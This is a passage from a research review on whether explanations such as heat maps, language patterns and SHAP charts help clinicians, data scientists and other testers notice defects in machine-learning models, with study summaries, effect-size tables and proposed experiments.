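In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, Qu, Guo and Wang (2025) tried to solve this problem for a program that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. The program treated "Chicago" as a sign of a fake review, which puzzles most readers. The researchers asked language models to suggest why such words were predictive. One suggestion was that fake reviews tend to use general terms and prominent names of places or brands. The researchers collected nine such patterns from 30 words.

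A plausible pattern might still be wrong, so Qu and colleagues checked whether the patterns helped four language models identify fake reviews. All four became more accurate. However, the patterns came from the language models' guesses and may not describe how the original program reached its answers.

In an experiment with 220 people, those who had learned the patterns were significantly better at spotting fake reviews without an AI's help than those who had seen only the highlighted words. Qu and colleagues then watched eight people judge reviews with the program's answers. All eight found the highlighted words alone confusing, and some invented reasons why those words were highlighted. When they also had the patterns, they reasoned about the writing style, and most accepted some patterns and rejected others.

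Neither study asked people to find a defect in the program, and a more understandable explanation could even make defects harder to find. "Chicago" was a good clue only in reviews of Chicago hotels. A program trained on the words in those reviews was 74% accurate on reviews of hotels in three other cities. Adding the patterns raised this to 78%. A tester who saw "Chicago" highlighted might rightly wonder whether the program would work elsewhere. A sensible-sounding reason for the word could end that suspicion even though the program still had the defect.

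The risk is smaller when an odd word is a reliable clue. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) studied explanations of why such words mattered in a program that classified texts as positive or not. "Problems" can indicate a positive text because people write "no problems". A tester who learned this would be right to stop worrying about the word.

Explanations based on examples may also help. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* reports that they reduced overreliance in AI-assisted decisions. For feature attributions, *Exploring the impact of explainable AI* describes the evidence on accuracy and overreliance as inconclusive.

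### How large the effects are

Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by how much individual results typically vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The figures for the apartments were calculated from the published test statistics. The studies measured different things, so only large differences between the values mean much.

| Study and change | Outcome | Result | Cohen's d | Type of outcome |
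|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues: forcing designs | Wrong ingredient accepted | 64% to 48% | 0.36 | Reduced overreliance only |
| Ghosh and colleagues: question about assumptions | Faulty plan or draft accepted | No significant change from no exercise | Not given | Overreliance only |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues: message about unusual apartments | Correction of the model's overestimate | Larger correction | About 0.33 and 0.35 | Reduced overreliance only |
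| Khanna and colleagues: structured procedure | Faults found | 8% to 23% | 1.12 | Defect detection |
| Khanna and colleagues: structured procedure | Reports that matched a fault | 12% to 18% | 0.51 | Defect detection |
| Qu and colleagues: language patterns | Fake reviews spotted without AI | Better than with words alone | Not given | Neither |

The largest effect is on defect detection, but only one study measured it. Participants in that study only had to look for problems, whereas those in the meal and apartment studies had to make decisions of their own. The difference in effect size may therefore reflect the task as much as the method.

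### An experiment with the dog models

A decisive experiment would need to separate reading a heat map from looking harder at a photograph. Testers could rate the sound and background-dependent dog models from 2020, seeing only photographs that both models labelled correctly. The researchers would assign them at random to four groups:

- **Ordinary display:** testers see the photographs, labels and heat maps, and rate the models as they did in 2020.
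- **Forced reading:** before rating a model, testers outline the area each map marks most strongly, name what is there, and predict the model's answer if that area changed.
- **Forced looking:** testers do the same exercise without maps, outlining the area they think the model used.
- **Practice and forced reading:** testers first judge several other models from their maps, learning after each one whether it was defective, and then do the forced-reading exercise.

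The main measure would be how much higher each tester rates the sound model than the defective one. If effort is the obstacle, making testers read the maps should widen this gap more than making them look at the photographs. If both widen it equally, the benefit comes from attention to the photographs. If the gap widens only after practice, the maps contain usable evidence but people need to learn how to read it.

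If the gap stays the same in every group while the time rises, the maps probably contain little that people can use, even with practice. With 64 testers in each group, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between any two groups.

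## Whether experts rely on predictions as much as other participants

If people judge a model by its predictions because they have nothing at stake or don't know how to read an explanation, professionals should use explanations more than other participants do and catch more defects. If explanations contain little that anyone can use, expertise should make little difference.

Knowing the subject and knowing machine learning help an expert in different ways. A doctor who knows what pneumonia looks like can check a model's diagnosis, so may see less need for an explanation. An engineer who knows how models fail can better work out what it implies when an explanation highlights a canyon. Most of the people who tested the dog-breed model in the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues had some experience of machine learning and a guide to the breeds, so they had a little of both kinds of knowledge.

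### Clinicians and biased models

The main evidence on experts comes from a randomised study that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. In an AI-assisted task, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their test results and chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

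According to The Hospitalist, each clinician judged two patients alone, six with an AI's ratings, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. According to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), the ratings in three of the six AI cases came from systematically biased models, which the researchers had trained to rely on something irrelevant. One model, for example, rated pneumonia as likely for anyone aged 80 or over.

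The researchers randomly chose 226 of the clinicians to see a heat map of the X-ray with each rating, while the other 231 saw only the rating. With the biased models, the maps highlighted irrelevant features. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how far their accuracy moved from that level, in percentage points.

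| Model | Ratings only | Ratings and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians lost with the biased models, and Healthcare Dive reports that this improvement was not significant. If clinicians had used the maps to detect the bias, the maps should have helped much more with the biased models than with the standard one, but they raised accuracy by 2.2 points with the biased models and 1.5 points with the standard one.

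Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the faults to be obvious and had highlighted only areas unrelated to the illness. They had expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the ratings.

Ignorance of machine learning may be part of the reason they did not. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 66.7% of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased, and only 31.6% had used decision support tools before. A doctor who has never heard of a model relying on age might assume that the highlighted bone is a subtle sign of disease. But knowing that models can be biased may not be enough. In the 2022 dog study, a warning about spurious signals did not change the median ratings of people who saw heat maps.

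The clinicians were also less able than the dog testers to check the labels, despite their training. They got about a quarter of the diagnoses wrong on their own. With the biased models, their accuracy fell mainly because they diagnosed illnesses that patients did not have. Expertise makes labels easier to check only if the cases are easy enough for an expert to be sure of the answer.

Other studies of specialists found that heat maps or similar explanations added little to an AI's predictions. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when they also had SmoothGrad maps, but the second gain was not significant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians'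 accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with AI predictions, and explanations brought no significant further improvement (p = 0.34). Both studies tested whether explanations improved AI-assisted diagnoses, not whether they exposed a planted bias.

Specialists sometimes accept an answer and reject the reasons for it, at least when researchers ask about both. In *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians*, a small study of Alzheimer's diagnosis, specialists judged an AI's predictions for five patients, all of them correct, and its rationale for each. In 14% of their responses, the specialists agreed with the prediction but thought the reasons were wrong, as a tester should with the background-dependent dog model. The researchers had not planted a fault, so it is unclear whether those specialists had found a real one.

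### Data scientists and faulty data

In 2020, Kaur and colleagues tested people who knew machine learning on a task close to model debugging. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. They then built those problems into the income data and questions they gave to 11 other data scientists. They counted a problem as found if a participant expressed any confusion or suspicion about it, or wanted more testing.

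| Problem | Found by |
|---|---|
| The data came from 1994 and might be out of date | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty wrong predictions were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| Some high earners' ages had been replaced with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Two columns both recorded education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Federal employment appeared under three different names | 1 of 11 |

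Participants could recognise the first two problems from general knowledge of machine learning. To find the other four, they had to notice something wrong in the data or the charts, and they did so in only 11 of 44 opportunities. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at an average of 5.6 out of 7. Several trusted the explanation tools because they were popular and publicly available.

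In the researchers' survey of 197 data scientists, about two-thirds rated a model above the middle of the scale for readiness to deploy, although its data contained the same faults. Most of those who gave high ratings relied on intuition from past work rather than a careful reading of the charts. One thought the performance figures looked good and wrote, "based on my experience with such numbers, I would deploy it". Some sceptics also wanted better performance figures, and one objected that there was no overall test score.

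Other participants used the charts but found reasons to accept what they saw. One person, whose charts had deliberately rearranged feature names, still made up a plausible story about why the model predicted a high income. Rationalizing a faulty explanation is a different failure from ignoring it, and professional experience may even make such stories easier to invent.

More experienced data scientists read the charts more accurately and gave lower deployment ratings. They were also less confident that the model was reasonable, though Kaur and colleagues overstate this relationship when they call it strong. The correlation was −0.27, so experience accounted for only about 7% of the variation in confidence. One participant with four years' experience saw no warning signs in the rearranged charts, while another with two months' experience worried about the spike in the ages.

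The lower ratings also don't show that experience helps people tell good models from bad ones. Everyone in the survey judged a model trained on faulty data, so experienced people may simply rate all models lower. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, which is another reason for caution.

The design of the explanation affected even professionals who knew machine learning. Some participants saw charts of a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, so each effect can be drawn directly. Others saw charts from SHAP, a method that calculates how much each feature contributed to a more complex model's prediction. The first group read their charts more accurately, found the task less demanding and were more suspicious of the model when the feature names had been rearranged.

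### Starting from bad outputs

Interviews with practitioners suggest another reason experts might miss a defect that does not show in the labels. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) reports interviews with 22 people from 20 companies who worked on machine-learning models. They commonly checked a model on test cases where they knew how it should behave. Many had tried explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP to understand particular outputs, especially unexpected ones, but were uneasy about these methods. One found that LIME gave very different results each time.

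*Industry Practitioners Perspectives on AI Model Quality* (2024) similarly describes developers first picking out bad outputs, such as irrelevant search results, and then using explanations to find the cause.

This is a sensible way to handle defects that show in the labels. But a model that labels every dog correctly by relying on the scenery produces no bad output to investigate, so a developer who works this way may never look at its heat maps. Research cited in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026) found that engineers use explanation tools mainly for debugging and developing models. This does not show that engineers use the tools to discover defects, because they may start debugging only after seeing an error.

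Newer debugging tools can follow the same order. *HiBug2* (2025) presents a tool for finding groups of images on which a classifier makes many mistakes. Four computer vision practitioners tried it on a model that identified bear species, and all four preferred it to an earlier version. The study did not measure how many defects they found.

The people Hong and colleagues interviewed had some checks that could reveal a hidden defect. They ranked a model's features by importance and asked whether the ranking was plausible. One said the most important features were usually obvious and the interesting ones began at about the fifth or sixth. A person who looked only at the top of such a list might miss a suspicious feature lower down.

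Companies also combine the two kinds of expertise. Hong and colleagues use the term "model breakers" for people such as doctors and business analysts, who may know little about machine learning but can tell the model's builders when its behaviour makes no sense. A data scientist in healthcare said that discussions with other staff had sometimes revealed that a feature was badly biasing a model. Jabbour's clinicians and Kaur's data scientists worked alone, so a team might find more defects than they did.

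Companies also use explanations to persuade coworkers to trust a model, and many of the people Hong and colleagues interviewed said this often took priority over finding defects. Someone preparing charts for that purpose has little incentive to look for one that makes the model look bad. However, these are people's own accounts of what they do, and they may not be entirely reliable, since the confident data scientists missed most of the planted faults.

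### Marking spurious concepts

People may need less expertise when an explanation names the features a model uses. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) studied models that first score a photograph for concepts such as "hooked beak" or "beach", then choose a label from those scores. Six computer science graduate students marked any concepts that seemed irrelevant to the task. This was part of debugging, but the students did not have to decide whether a model was sound.

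The students knew what to look for, because their instructions described a model that recognised wolves by snow. They worked on models that distinguished waterbirds from landbirds and cats from dogs. One type of model represented each concept with patches from training images, and the other used words. Two students marked each trained model.

With image patches, the students agreed 97.9% of the time about the bird models and 82.4% about the cat-and-dog models. With words, they agreed only 51.4% and 44.8% of the time. The high agreement with patches may not be a sign of skill. The patch-based models had between 100 and 200 concepts, so if both students left most of them unmarked, they would agree about most concepts even if they marked different ones as spurious.

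A better test is whether their choices improved the models. The researchers measured accuracy on the group of images each model handled worst, such as waterbirds photographed on land. They tried deleting the marked concepts, and also retraining the models to stop them relying on those concepts.

| Model | Original | Concepts deleted | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, image patches | 71.9% | 74.4% | 79.4% |
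| Cats and dogs, image patches | 52.4% | 55.0% | 57.3% |
| Birds, words | 25.8% | 13.9% | 51.9% |
| Cats and dogs, words | 84.5% | 73.9% | 89.3% |

Deleting concepts made the word-based models worse, perhaps because they had only 10 to 30 concepts and too few good ones remained. Retraining improved all four averages, which suggests that the students had marked many of the right concepts. However, results for the word-based bird model varied widely.

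The task apparently required little technical knowledge, only everyday knowledge such as that a beach is not part of a bird. Enouen and Galhotra also had a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, mark the word-based concepts from their names alone. Retraining with its choices gave an accuracy on the worst group of 58.3% for birds and 87.5% for cats and dogs, close to the results with the students' choices.

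The students' success is consistent with the 2022 dog study, in which only participants given both a warning and concept scores rejected the defective model. But it doesn't show that experts resist being influenced by correct labels, because the students were judging concepts rather than predictions and already knew that the models had faults of this kind.

### Experts with something at stake

None of these experiments gave experts a real decision about a model whose labels looked right. Jabbour's clinicians answered a web survey, so no patient depended on their answers. The data scientists in Kaur's survey received a $20 gift card and could win headphones for good written answers. Experts may take more care at work than in a study.

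Direct comparisons between experts and other people are also scarce. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, 2025) describes separate studies of experts and lay people. Both groups of experts had the same model, while the lay groups had either an accurate or an inaccurate one. This design cannot show whether experts are better than lay people at noticing when a model is inaccurate.

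A hospital about to buy a program that reads chest X-rays could provide a better test. Radiologists, machine-learning engineers and pairs with one of each would review several programs and decide which were fit to buy. Some programs would be sound, and others would rely on markers that identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken. Every program would correctly label all the X-rays the reviewers saw. Half of the reviewers would see heat maps as well as labels. All the reviewers would know that the researchers might have planted defective programs, which the researchers would withdraw before the hospital bought anything. Other people with the same backgrounds would judge the same programs in an ordinary survey.

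If ignorance of machine learning is the main obstacle, engineers with heat maps should reject more of the defective programs than radiologists with heat maps, but no more of the sound ones. If low stakes are the obstacle, reviewers with heat maps should do better in the real purchase than in the survey. If heat maps don't help even the pairs in the real purchase, the problem is more likely to be the maps than the people reading them.
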